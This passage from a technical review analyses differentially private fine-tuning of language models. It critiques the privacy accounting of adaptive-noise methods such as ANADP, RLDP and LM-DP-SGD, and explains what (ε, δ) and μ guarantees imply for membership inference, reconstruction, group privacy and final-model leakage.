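A program may also use the raw data to choose the split, provided that it treats the selection as a private release. Biccari and Song prove that if a selection procedure uses ρ_sel of the privacy budget and always returns a noise schedule that uses at most ρ_max in total, then releasing both the schedule and the trained model uses at most ρ_sel + ρ_max. The training noise must be independent of the selection noise.

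Selecting the split uses some of the privacy budget, so it helps only if the better split outweighs the effect of the extra noise in training. If the total budget is 0.5 and the selection uses 0.05, training gets 0.45. Under the square-root law, noise damage is inversely proportional to the training budget, so it rises by 11 per cent. In the earlier four-step example, the damage from the best split would rise to 142, still below the 176 of an even split. But apart from the run whose learning rate rose partway, every improvement that Biccari and Song measured was below 8 per cent, so a selection that used a tenth of the budget would have cancelled those gains.

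### ANADP: noise by importance

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Differential Privacy through Adaptive Noise Allocation* (Li, Zmigrod and colleagues, 2024) presents ANADP, a method that gives every weight its own noise level. At each step, ANADP multiplies each weight by its gradient and takes the absolute value, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. It keeps running averages of this estimate and of how much the estimate fluctuates, and multiplies the two to get an importance score. It then rescales the scores to average 1, clips the gradient and adds noise to it with variance σ₀²/score for each weight, so more important weights get less noise.

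Li and colleagues argue that the overall noise stays the same as in DP-SGD, so the same privacy proof applies. This argument fails the noise test. Take two weights with scores of 1.5 and 0.5, a clipping norm of 1 and σ₀ = 1. The noise variances are 0.67 and 2, which average 1.33, so even the average isn't preserved. The effect on privacy depends on where a record's gradient lies:

| Record's clipped gradient | μ with equal noise | μ with ANADP's noise |
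|---|---|---|
| Entirely in the important weight | 1 | 1.22 |
| Spread equally over both weights | 1 | 1 |
| Entirely in the unimportant weight | 1 | 0.71 |

Making the scores average 1 preserves the guarantee for a record whose gradient is spread equally over all weights. But with a single clip, the weight with the least noise determines the guarantee, so if the highest score is 9, μ is three times the stated value.

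ANADP also fails the information test, because it calculates the scores from the raw gradient of the current batch. An email that strongly affects one weight raises that weight's score, which reduces the noise where the email is easiest to detect. The program could avoid this by calculating scores from the current weights and the noisy gradients of earlier steps. To pass the noise test as well, it could rescale the gradient before clipping it once, as described earlier for layers.

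The last line of the published ANADP algorithm updates the weights with the raw gradient instead of the noisy one, which would remove all privacy protection. This is probably a misprint, since models trained with ANADP were less accurate and leaked less than models trained without privacy. The published formula also allows scores of zero or below, for which the noise variance has no meaning.

Li and colleagues tested ANADP at a stated ε of 8 on four tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. They fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa in three ways: updating all weights, using LoRA, and using adapters, which are small trainable layers inserted into the model. ANADP was more accurate than DP-SGD in all 24 comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points. However, ANADP's true privacy guarantee is unknown and may be weaker than stated, so some or all of this gain could come from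 weaker privacy protection.

To measure leakage, Li and colleagues trained on Enron emails and computed the exposure of phone numbers. For names, they used the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the true name in the model's ranking of candidates. Both measures were far lower with ANADP and DP-SGD than without privacy, and the differences between the two methods were not statistically significant. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their scores identify weights that matter for the task, which may not be the weights that hold private information.

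### RLDP: a learned controller

*Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) uses a second, small neural network to control the noise. The method, RLDP, trains LoRA matrices and treats each pair, B and A, as a group. It clips each record's gradient for pair i to a norm of C_i, sums the clipped gradients, and adds noise with standard deviation σC_i to the sum.

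For the first 50 steps, the program sets each C_i to the median gradient length in that pair. At regular intervals after that, the controller receives a summary of the latest batch, including the quartiles of the gradient lengths, the loss, the perplexity and the privacy budget used so far. It then chooses a new clipping norm for each pair and adjusts σ, which all pairs share. The controller learns during the same run, and its reward is the improvement in the model's predictions per unit of ε used.

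Nearly all of this information comes from the private records without noise, so RLDP fails the information test. The published algorithm also returns the trained controller with the model, and the controller has learned from the same raw statistics. Adding noise to the inputs would not be enough to fix the accounting, because RLDP uses an approximate Gaussian accountant for random batches, and adaptively chosen noise would require a valid privacy filter instead.

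The noise test reveals a larger problem in the privacy accounting. Each pair has noise of σ times its own clipping norm, so by the joint-release rule the accountant should use σ/√n for n pairs. The published formula and algorithm use σ without dividing it by √n, and their only other inputs are the sampling rate and the number of steps.

In the Mistral-7B run with a stated ε of 5, σ settled at about 0.41. The model has 64 pairs of LoRA matrices, on two projections in each of its 32 layers. A record that reaches the clipping norm in every pair would move the joint release by nearly 20 standard deviations, whereas the accountant allows for 2.5. Anyone who saw the noisy gradients could then detect that record whenever a batch included it, and over three epochs of random batches, there is a 95 per cent chance that this happens at least once. If the code follows the published algorithm, the stated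 ε of 5 is far too low.

This calculation describes the worst-case record and an observer who sees every step, so it doesn't show that the finished model reveals anyone's data. But it affects the comparison with ordinary DP-SGD, which clips the whole gradient once. At the same σ, RLDP with 64 pairs can have a signal-to-noise ratio up to eight times that of DP-SGD.

Khadangi and colleagues trained four models on records of 101,766 hospital stays, which they turned into text with a fixed template. RLDP had lower perplexity than the best of the other methods in all 20 combinations of model and budget. The average reduction was 5.4 per cent, from under 1 per cent for Mistral-7B at ε = 8 to 30 per cent for GPT-2 at ε = 0.5. RLDP matched the best competitor's final perplexity after 13 to 36 per cent of the training steps. The controller typically began with wide clipping norms and slightly more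 noise, then tightened the norms and reduced the noise by 8 to 12 per cent. It is unclear whether that pattern or the weaker accounting produced the gains. A run with σ multiplied by √n would help separate the two explanations.

GeoClip, one of the competing methods, uses only noisy gradients to choose how to rescale gradients, according to Khadangi and colleagues. The program is allowed to use noisy gradients, so an adaptive method doesn't need the raw data.

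The leakage results are hard to interpret. Khadangi and colleagues state that RLDP was never easier to attack by membership inference than the best alternative. Their results contradict this on Mistral-7B at ε = 0.5, where one version of RLDP had an AUC of 0.651 and the other methods had AUCs between 0.327 and 0.436. The team also counts lower AUCs as better protection, and most AUCs in the study, for all methods, are around 0.35. An AUC of 0.35 means that the attack usually ranks non-members above members, so an attacker who reversed its ranking would reach 0.65.

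The attack may be measuring something other than membership. If members and non-members come from the same pool of records, a budget of ε = 0.5 keeps the expected AUC of any attack between about 0.38 and 0.62. Ordinary DP-SGD's guarantee isn't in doubt, yet its AUC at that budget was between 0.327 and 0.366, below this range. A difference between the member and non-member texts, or an error in the test, seems more likely than a real leak. The scored passages also had average perplexities from the tens to the tens of thousands, while the same models had perplexities below 2.2 on held-out records. RLDP's AUCs are therefore weak evidence, whether of leakage (at 0.651) or of protection (at the lower values).

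For the canary test, the team planted ten random ten-character strings of letters and digits and sampled 4,000 continuations from each model. They measured overlap as the number of distinct characters the outputs and canaries shared, divided by the number in either. One version of RLDP had less overlap than every competing method in 11 of the 20 combinations. Most scores for all methods were between 0.10 and 0.18, and two unrelated random strings of this kind would score about 0.14. For sequences of two or more characters, the overlap was close to zero under every method. The results include no model trained without noise, so it is unclear whether the test can detect memorisation.

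### LM-DP-SGD: weights based on attack risk

LM-DP-SGD aims to protect the layers that reveal the most about membership. Meng, Huang and colleagues designed it for services that let users see the output of a model's hidden layers (*Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training*, 2026). They first train a similar model on public data, then attack each of its layers separately and treat a layer as risky if the attack makes few errors.

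During private training, the program calculates a weight for each layer l:

w_l ∝ (attack error rate in layer l)^r · average over the batch of (gradient length in layer l ÷ clipped length of the whole gradient).

The exponent r controls how strongly the risk affects the weights, which the program rescales so that their squares add up to 1. For each record, the program keeps the direction of the gradient in layer l but sets the gradient's length there to w_l times the record's total clipped length. It then adds the same level of noise to every layer. Risky layers get a smaller share of the gradient, so the noise hides more of their gradients.

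With fixed weights, the method would pass the noise test, because each record's contribution has a total length of at most C across all layers and the noise is proportional to C. The error rates pass the information test because they come from public data. But the program calculates the average gradient length from the private batch without adding noise, so one record can change the weights, and through them the contribution of every other record in the batch.

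Suppose a batch contains 100 emails whose gradients all point the same way, with length 0.6 in the lower layer and 0.8 in the upper one. With C = 1 and equal attack error rates, the weights are 0.6 and 0.8, and the contributions add up to (60, 80). If the batch also includes an email whose gradient has length 10, all in the lower layer, that email's clipped length is 1, so its ratio for the lower layer is 10. This changes the weights for the whole batch to 0.66 and 0.75. The sum becomes (66.5, 75.3), a change of about 8, while the noise allows for a change of 1.

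Meng and colleagues bound the length of each record's contribution and treat this as a bound on how much the sum can change. They then state that computing the weights uses no privacy budget because it requires only the gradients and the public error rates, but the gradients are private. The example above contradicts the bound on the sum's change, so the published proof doesn't establish the stated guarantee. The example uses an artificial dataset, so it doesn't show how much a model trained on real data would leak. Calculating the average lengths from the noisy gradients of earlier steps would avoid the problem.

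The experiments used convolutional image classifiers, not language models, at a stated ε of 5 for handwritten digits and 8 for the other datasets. The attacker saw the output of one hidden layer and had to decide whether an image was in the training set. The table gives the attack's accuracy in per cent, where random guessing would give 50.

| Dataset | First layer, DP-SGD | First layer, LM-DP-SGD | Last tested layer, DP-SGD | Last tested layer, LM-DP-SGD |
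|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 67.2 | 68.3 | 70.9 | 69.2 |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 57.0 | 59.0 | 69.8 | 67.9 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 49.7 | 52.5 | 64.7 | 61.8 |
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | 57.1 | 60.6 | 68.5 | 65.6 |

The attack worked best on the last tested layer under both methods. LM-DP-SGD reduced the attack's accuracy there by 1.7 to 2.9 percentage points but increased it on the first layer in every case. The method thus moved protection from the early layers to the late ones, which is useful if an attacker can choose the layer to attack. Classification accuracy stayed within about two points of the best alternative. These results don't measure whether a language model reproduces text from its training data.

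### Why attacks cannot establish a guarantee

All three papers report attacks alongside their privacy arguments, but failed attacks can't replace a valid proof. Differential privacy limits how well any test can distinguish any two datasets that differ by one record. An experiment tries a few tests on one dataset, so it can only show that leakage is at least as high as those tests found.

Testing a small number of trained models can miss a rare privacy failure. For example, a program that has a 1 in 100 chance of publishing all its training records on each run, and otherwise outputs pure noise, can't satisfy any finite ε at δ = 10^−5. Yet a tester who trained 20 models with it would have an 82 per cent chance of seeing no leak.

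A model can also resist an attack without any privacy protection. In the experiments by Kapelinski and Kreutz described earlier, two of four models trained without noise already had canary exposures close to chance. A similar result for an adaptive method would therefore be weak evidence that its noise protects the data. At a budget as large as ε = 8, the guarantee also allows a membership attack to be correct up to 99.97 per cent of the time when members and non-members are equally common. The attack accuracies of 60 to 70 per cent for LM-DP-SGD are therefore compatible with its stated budget and with much larger ones.

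Attacks are better suited to disproving a guarantee than to confirming one. At ε = 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, an attack's true-positive rate can be at most about 1.65 per cent. If a well-designed test reached 5 per cent over enough independent training runs, the stated budget would be wrong despite the proof.

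## What a fixed budget promises about one person's secret

A valid (ε, δ) guarantee limits how likely a model is to reproduce a secret, such as the phone number in an email signature. This limit depends on how easy the secret is to guess, how many records contain it, and details of the run that ε and δ leave out.

### A secret in one record

Prompting a fine-tuned model uses the private data only through the finished model, so the guarantee for training also covers the answers. If an answer contains the secret with probability p when training leaves the record out, the probability with the record included is at most

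e^ε · p + δ.

Suppose a model would produce a secret one time in a million without ever having seen the record. At ε = 8, e^ε is 2,981, so including the record raises the probability to at most 0.3 per cent, plus δ. At ε = 1, the limit is 2.7 in a million, plus δ. A δ of 10^−5 adds ten in a million, so reducing ε further would barely lower the limit unless δ fell too.

These probabilities average over the noise in training as well as the randomness in the answers. Under a limit of 0.3 per cent, three in every thousand possible training runs could therefore end in a model that gives the secret every time. The value of p must also cover the whole attack. If the attacker collects 1,000 answers, the chance that at least one contains the secret by luck can be as high as 0.1 per cent, and 2,981 times that is more than 1, so the guarantee sets no useful limit.

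We can get a tighter limit from a membership test that declares the record a member whenever the secret appears. The test's false-positive rate is p, and its true-positive rate is the probability we want to limit. That probability is therefore at most the highest true-positive rate that any membership attack can reach at a false-positive rate of p. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) proves that the same limit applies to an attacker's chance of singling out a person, inferring an attribute or reconstructing a record. In each case, p is the attacker's best chance of success without the model.

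For Gaussian noise with total cost μ, the limit is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + μ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. A budget of ε = 8 at δ = 10^−5 corresponds to μ = 1.67, according to the conversion table that Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, provide. The formulas then give these limits:

| Chance without the record | Limit from ε = 8, δ = 10^−5 alone | Limit from μ = 1.67 |
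|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| 1 in 10,000 (a four-digit code) | 29.8% | 2.0% |
| 1 in 10 (a common diagnosis) | 99.97% | 65% |

In the last row, e^ε · p is far above 1. The pair still gives 99.97 per cent because the guarantee also applies to the probability that the secret does not appear, which can't shrink by more than a factor of about e^ε. So the same budget protects a random code much better than a diagnosis that an attacker could guess anyway.

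### A secret in two records

If a second email contains the same secret, the calculation has to add the two emails one at a time. With one of them included, the probability is at most e^ε p + δ. Adding the other multiplies this by e^ε and adds δ again:

e^ε (e^ε p + δ) + δ = e^(2ε) p + (1 + e^ε) δ.

The budget for the pair of emails is therefore ε = 16, with a δ that is 2,982 times larger. Since e^16 is about 8.9 million, the limit for the one-in-a-million secret is 8.9, which rules out nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1.

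This rule is called group privacy. For k records it gives a budget of kε, and δ grows by a factor of (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). The rule uses only ε and δ, so it is looser than necessary for Gaussian noise. Two records can shift each noisy sum by at most 2C, which doubles μ from 1.67 to 3.34 and puts the limit at 7.9 per cent. With three records, the limit is 60 per cent. For a signature that appears in 310 emails, even the exact calculation leaves practically no protection.

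### Records, people and secrets

Most private fine-tuning protects single records, so people with many records get the weakest protection. In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) prepared 240,173 training records from the Enron emails. The median sender had 2 records, the average was 13.2 and the maximum was 5,049. User-level differential privacy compares datasets that differ by all of one person's records, so the same ε and δ hold for every sender.

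Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with LoRA and compared two ways of protecting all of a sender's emails together. The first keeps at most k emails per sender and adds enough noise to satisfy the group privacy rule, using a tighter calculation designed for DP-SGD. The second, user-wise DP-SGD, draws a batch of senders, averages the gradients from several of each sender's emails and clips that average to norm C, so one sender can change the sum by at most C. But there are only about 18,200 senders, so a batch of senders includes any one sender about 13 times as often as a batch of the same number of emails would include any one email. This weakens the privacy amplification from sampling, so the method needs more noise.

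At ε = 8, the fine-tuned model's perplexity (lower is better) was 28.51 with group privacy and 28.32 with user-wise DP-SGD. At ε = 1, it was 33.50 and 33.36. Chua and colleagues conclude that the user-wise method is better, but the gap is small. In a separate test at ε = 8, group privacy reached 28.23 when the program kept each sender's ten longest emails. Without noise, the two methods reached 19.53 and 18.64, so user-level protection raises perplexity far more than choosing the worse method does.

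An email can reveal a secret about someone other than its sender. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Alice writing to Bob that she hopes he is recovering well from surgery. If each email is assigned only to its sender, Bob's user-level guarantee doesn't cover that email. The paper instead assigns each email to its sender and every recipient. Replacing the text of every email Bob sent or received would then barely change the distribution of models that training produces. This definition protects what the emails contain but not who wrote to whom.

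Limiting each person to k training examples requires discarding data, because an email, for example, counts towards the limit of everyone on it. Ganesh and colleagues tested this on the abstracts of 1.7 million research papers, treating the authors as the people to protect. Their program considered papers with the fewest authors first and kept each one unless an author had already reached the limit. With k = 2, it kept 370,019 abstracts, close to the maximum possible of 374,663. But the selection favoured papers with few authors, and this bias harmed the model as much as cutting ε by a factor of √2 or more.

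A secret can also spread beyond the emails that a person sends or receives, for instance when two colleagues discuss a third. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, therefore warns that a secret can leak even under user-level protection. It cites an argument that the ideal unit is the secret itself, wherever it appears. That unit is hard to apply because a program would first have to find every copy and paraphrase. For text from the open internet, Kulynych and colleagues regard a single document as the more feasible unit, so their limits describe the risk to a document rather than to a person. Some new methods protect even less of a person's data. The guarantee in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) covers one prompt, so someone who wrote k prompts has only group privacy.

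### Why splitting the budget can't fix the unit

Suppose a person's k records all take part in every step, and their clipped gradients point the same way. Together they can shift the sum at step t by kC, or k/σ_t standard deviations of the noise. The total for the person is

μ_person² = Σ (k/σ_t)² = k² · Σ 1/σ_t².

The k² factors out of the sum, so the person-level μ is k times the record-level μ however the noise is divided among steps. It also factors out when each layer l has its own clipping norm C_l and noise s_l, because the person's total is then Σ (kC_l/s_l)².

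With random batches, μ again grows by a factor of about k, even though a batch rarely contains all k records. This follows from the approximate formula for random batches, because a step includes at least one of the records with probability about kp, where p is now the sampling probability and kp is small.

Putting a person's k records in separate batches reduces the factor from k to √k if the run uses constant noise, no random sampling, and each record only once. The person then shifts k separate sums by C each. However, separating the records requires knowing which ones belong to the same person, and a program with that information could provide user-level protection directly.

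### Two runs with the same ε and δ

Even with the right unit, an (ε, δ) pair is only one point on a run's privacy profile, and two runs can share that point but differ everywhere else. Two extreme single-step runs show this most clearly. The rare-inclusion run includes each record with probability 0.021 and adds almost no noise. The full-batch run includes every record and has σ = 1, so μ = 1.

| | Rare inclusion, almost no noise | Full batch, σ = 1 |
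|---|---|---|
| δ at ε = 1 | 0.021 | 0.127 |
| δ at ε = 2 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| δ at ε = 4.38 | 0.021 | 0.00001 |
| Highest membership accuracy, members and non-members equally likely | 51% | 69% |
| Limit for a one-in-a-million secret | 2.1% | 0.009% |

Both runs satisfy ε = 2 at δ = 0.021, where their profiles cross. The full-batch run gives an attacker moderate evidence about everyone. The rare-inclusion run usually reveals nothing about a given record, but about one time in 50 it reveals everything. It is therefore safer than the full-batch run if a membership attack is judged by average accuracy, but more than 200 times worse for the rare secret.

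Profiles can't cross when both runs consist of Gaussian steps that use every record. In such runs, μ alone determines the profile, however the designer splits the noise, and a larger μ means weaker protection at every point. Two such runs that share an (ε, δ) pair with δ above zero therefore have the same profile. When profiles cross in DP-SGD, the cause is random sampling, and the profiles' shape depends on the sampling rate, the noise and the number of steps.

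Two runs with the same reported ε can also differ in privacy if they used different accounting methods. At δ = 10^−5, an ε of 5.30 corresponds to μ = 1 under Bun and Steinke's simple conversion but to μ of about 1.18 under the exact formula.

### Reconstruction at a fixed budget

Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, measured how much these differences matter for reconstructing a record. Their attacker sees every noisy gradient, knows all the training data except one record, and has a list of ten equally likely candidates for it, so guessing succeeds 10 per cent of the time. The upper bound on the attacker's success is the largest probability any event can have with the record included, given that its probability without the record is at most 10 per cent. For DP-SGD with random batches, they estimated this bound by simulation.

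The attack subtracts the known records' gradients from each noisy sum. It then computes the clipped gradient each candidate would have produced and scores how well it aligns with the remainder. The attack guesses the candidate with the highest total score. With random batches, most steps leave the record out, so the attack adds up only each candidate's top *k* scores, where *k* is the number of steps expected to include the record.

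They trained classifiers of handwritten digits for 100 steps at different sampling rates, adjusting the noise each time to keep the budget at ε = 4 and δ = 10^−5.

| Sampling rate | Upper bound on success | Success of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 20% | about 15% |
| 0.99 | about 35% | about 32% |

At a sampling rate of 0.01, the record is used in one step on average, and in 37 per cent of runs it is never used. The noise multiplier is about 0.6, so the record stands out when it is used. These rare, revealing outcomes largely determine ε at such a small δ, while a typical run reveals little. At a sampling rate of 0.99, the noise multiplier is about 11, and each step adds a little evidence in nearly every run. The Gaussian formula for a full batch gives a limit of 36 per cent, which is consistent with the simulated bound. Hayes and colleagues found that taking more steps at the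 same ε also generally raised the bound.

The list of candidates has a large effect. Without one, their best attack began to reconstruct handwritten digits well only at an ε between 100 and 1,000, and small colour photographs only between 1,000 and 10,000. With ten candidates, the Gaussian limit is already 76 per cent at ε = 10.

Two papers from autumn 2026 explain why whole records are hard to reconstruct. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (2026) studies private linear regression and finds that reconstruction from the final model becomes feasible when the total privacy budget ρ is about as large as the number of dimensions in the data. A budget of μ = 1.67 corresponds to ρ = 1.4, while even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) gives lower bounds on reconstruction error that remain useful above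 ε = 10, but they describe the average over a population, and individual records can be less well protected. Neither result gives much assurance about a short secret, because a four-digit code has only 10,000 possible values, and an attacker who already knows some of the digits has far fewer to consider.

### Measuring the excess vulnerability

*Beyond the Calibration Point* (Kaissis, Kolek and colleagues, 2024) reduces the gap between two profiles to a single number. It considers an attacker who starts with some belief about whether a record was in the data, sees the output of a run and makes the guess with the lowest error rate. The excess vulnerability of one run over another is the most by which the first run lowers that error rate relative to the second, over all starting beliefs. In the single-step example, an attacker who starts at even odds is wrong 31 per cent of the time under the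 full batch and at least 49 per cent under rare inclusion, so the full batch has an excess vulnerability of at least 0.18 over rare inclusion.

They compared a run of 500 steps, at a sampling rate of 0.01 and σ = 0.54, with runs of 534 to 1,500 steps at sampling rates from 0.04 to 0.9. Every run satisfied ε = 8 at δ = 10^−5. The excess vulnerability rose to about 0.12, and the sampling rate affected it more than the number of steps did. In Hayes and colleagues' experiments, a difference of 0.12 corresponds to the rise in the reconstruction bound from about 20 to 35 per cent.

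A higher noise multiplier σ can therefore go with weaker protection if a larger sampling rate or more steps keep ε the same. Kaissis and colleagues re-examined seven runs from an earlier study of image classifiers, all at ε = 8 with the same sampling rate. Excess vulnerability rose as σ and the number of steps increased together. The most accurate model had σ = 3, so the runs with higher σ were both less accurate and more vulnerable than that one.

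These comparisons assume an attacker who sees every step, and each run kept its noise constant. With random batches, an uneven schedule could also change the shape of the profile, because a few low-noise steps bring back some of the rare, revealing outcomes. Neither group measured the size of this effect. Hu and colleagues found that language models with the same ε and δ memorise very different amounts, but we can't assume that differences between profiles explain this, because their tests measured only the finished models.

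The rest of the profile can also depend on other people's choices. In some systems, each person sets their own privacy budget, and the program includes people with strict budgets in fewer batches. To keep the batch size constant, it must include everyone else more often, and it adjusts the noise so that each person's (ε, δ) pair still holds. In *Your Privacy Depends on Others*, Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues (2026) show that a group can exploit this by choosing budgets that make a particular person easier to detect. The attack worked against 62 per cent of the people they targeted without breaking anyone's stated guarantee. They propose that each person's guarantee include a cap on excess vulnerability as well as ε and δ.

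### Reporting more than one point

Gomez and colleagues propose reporting μ instead of a single (ε, δ) pair, even for runs with random batches. The designer computes the whole privacy profile with a numerical accountant, reports the smallest μ whose Gaussian profile is no more private than the real one at any point, and checks how closely the two profiles match. For an image classifier trained for 2,000 steps with σ = 9.4 and a sampling rate of about a third, ε is 8 at δ = 10^−5 and μ is 1.57. At a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, this μ caps the true-positive rate at 61 per cent, while the (ε, δ) pair alone allows 99.95 per cent.

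Reporting μ also avoids misleading comparisons between runs with different δ. Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10^−9 has μ = 1.26, so it protects better than noise with ε = 6 at δ = 10^−5, which has μ = 1.31.

According to Gomez and colleagues, the match is good for runs of at least 400 steps with σ of at least 2. In such runs, μ overstates an attacker's greatest possible advantage by at most two percentage points. The run with σ = 0.54 that Kaissis and colleagues started from falls outside that range. When the match is poor, Gomez and colleagues recommend publishing a table of the profile or the tightest other guarantee available. Even in the image-classifier example, where the match is good, the μ of 1.57 is accurate only down to the very small probabilities that the accountant resolves. No μ below about 4.8 is valid for every conceivable outcome, because there is a minuscule chance that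 all 2,000 batches include the same record.

Another option is to set a limit on the attack risk and choose the noise to meet it. Kulynych and colleagues did this when fine-tuning GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of film reviews, allowing the model to raise an attacker's chance of reconstructing a record by at most 15 percentage points. An older calculation based on Rényi accounting required so much noise to meet this limit that accuracy was 52 per cent. Calculating the risk from the full profile required less noise, and accuracy rose to 70 per cent.

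Such a figure can cover every chance of success an attacker might start with, or assume a particular one. Assuming a particular chance gives a more specific answer, but Kulynych and colleagues warn that an organisation could make a release look safe by assuming that attackers know very little. At μ = 1.67, a company that assumes 10,000 equally likely candidates for a secret can report a risk of at most 2 per cent. If the attacker has already narrowed the list to ten equally likely candidates, the limit is 65 per cent.

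## How the timing of noise affects what the final model reveals

The limits on membership inference and reconstruction described above mostly assume an attacker who sees every noisy update. But a bank that fine-tunes a model on its own servers shows those updates to nobody. It either publishes the finished weights or only lets customers query the model. Papers usually call this final-model setting "hidden-state" or "last-iterate".

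Anyone who saw all the updates could work out the final model from them, so the final model can't reveal more than the updates do, and the standard guarantee still holds. But the final model may reveal much less, because it mixes the noise from every step into one set of weights. Noise from step 300 can therefore help hide a record used at step 1. As a result, two noise schedules with the same certified budget can produce final models that leak different amounts.

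### Proofs for convex training

Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018) proved in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* that hiding the updates can strengthen the privacy guarantee. Suppose two runs start from slightly different weights and apply the same updates, each with fresh Gaussian noise. If no update moves the runs further apart, the final weights reveal less about the starting point with each step. After T steps, the privacy loss ρ is at most 1/T of its value after one step.

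In a run that uses 100 records once each, one per step, the first record's privacy loss is therefore 1/100 of the last one's, and its μ is a tenth as large. Unlike amplification by sampling, this doesn't require the order of the records to be random or secret. Feldman and colleagues also suggest ending the run with public records, which need no protection themselves, because the noise added in those steps helps to hide the private records. With m public records at the end, the error caused by the noise falls by a factor of √m.

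The proof requires a convex loss, which never curves downwards, and a learning rate small enough that updates don't overshoot badly. More precisely, *Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (2025) states that if the curvature of the loss always lies between m and M, an update with learning rate η multiplies the distance between two runs by at most the larger of |1 − ηm| and |1 − ηM|. With curvature between 1 and 4 and η = 0.1, that factor is at most 0.9.

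A factor below 1 greatly reduces μ for the final model in long runs. Suppose every step uses every record, and one record pushes the weights by the full clipping norm in the same direction each time. If each update multiplies earlier contributions by 0.9, the pushes add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, and their total never exceeds 10 clipping norms. The noise also builds up, and μ levels off at 4.36/σ. Under standard accounting, μ reaches that value after 19 steps and keeps rising, to 17.3/σ after 300.

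Chourasia, Ye and Shokri (2021), in *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent*, proved that the privacy loss levels off in this way when the training loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning its curvature is above some positive minimum everywhere. Their result covers training that uses the whole dataset at every step. Ye and Shokri (2022), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)*, extended it to training in batches, where each step that uses the record adds to its privacy loss and later steps that don't use the record reduce that loss.

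Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, dropped the requirement of a positive minimum curvature. Instead, their training procedure keeps the weights inside a bounded region, moving them back whenever an update takes them outside. The privacy loss then stops growing after about

n · D/(ηL)

steps, where n is the number of records, D is the width of the region and L is the greatest possible length of a gradient. The proof ignores everything that happened before the last n · D/(ηL) steps, because by then the two runs can be at most D apart, however different their histories. The noise in the remaining steps hides that distance.

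This threshold is too high to help most fine-tuning runs. D/(ηL) is the number of full-length updates needed to cross the region. It should be well above 1 for the model to learn anything, so with the 33,508 Enron emails, the privacy loss would level off only after tens of thousands of steps. Before the threshold, the bound grows with the number of steps as the standard one does, and Altschuler and Talwar prove that it can't be improved by more than a constant factor. With strongly convex losses, the threshold is much lower, about 1/(ηm) up to logarithmic factors.

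Neural networks break the assumptions behind all these proofs because their loss surfaces have ridges, and two runs on either side of a ridge move apart. DP-SGD also clips each gradient to limit its length, which can make two runs move apart even when the loss is convex. *Privacy of the last iterate in cyclically-sampled DP-SGD on nonconvex composite losses* (2024) points out that the earlier convex analyses assume a known limit on gradient length and don't study clipping.

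### A toy model of noise timing

The following toy model, which is not a published result, illustrates how the noise schedule affects the final model. Every step uses every record, and one record's clipped gradient always has the maximum length C and points in the same direction. Later updates shrink or enlarge the contribution of step t by a fixed factor, so the record's gradient and the noise from that step both reach the final model with weight w_t.

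In units of C, the record moves the final model by Σ w_t, and the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of √(Σ w_t²σ_t²). Dividing one by the other gives

μ_final = Σ w_t / √( Σ w_t² σ_t² ).

For an attacker who sees every update, μ = √(Σ 1/σ_t²). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that μ_final can't exceed this value. The two are equal only if the step charges are proportional to the weights w_t.

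The table compares three four-step schedules, all with a certified μ of 1. In the first row, the weights are 1, 1, 2 and 4, as in the earlier example where the third and fourth updates each halve existing errors. In the second row, later updates leave earlier contributions unchanged. The third row is the same except that the program releases the average of the four versions of the model. Step 1 affects all four versions and each later step affects one fewer, so the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1.

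| Weights of the four steps | σ² = 4, 4, 4, 4 | σ² = 8, 8, 4, 2 | σ² = 2, 4, 8, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 4 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.96 |

If later updates shrink earlier contributions, the schedule with the least noise at the end leaks the most, and constant noise leaks less. If all updates have equal weight, constant noise leaks more. At δ = 10^−5, μ = 1.00 corresponds to ε = 4.38, and μ = 0.85 to ε of about 3.6. The safest schedule depends on how training treats earlier updates and on which version of the model the program releases. For least-squares regression, *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* (2025) derives separate privacy formulas for releasing the last version, several versions or their average.

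In the first row, the schedule that leaks the most is also the one that the square-root law gives for best accuracy. In this model, the record's total push, Σ w_t, is the same under every schedule, so μ_final depends only on how much noise remains in the final weights. The square-root law minimises that noise and therefore maximises the leakage.

The accuracy gain then comes from giving up protection that the accountant doesn't count. If the noise in the square-root schedule is scaled up until μ_final falls from 1.00 to 0.85, the value for even noise, the noise damage rises from 128 to 176, the same as under the even schedule. The uneven schedule therefore has no advantage for a designer who cares only about the final model. The same is true for a record that takes part in only some of the steps, since its total push doesn't depend on the schedule either.

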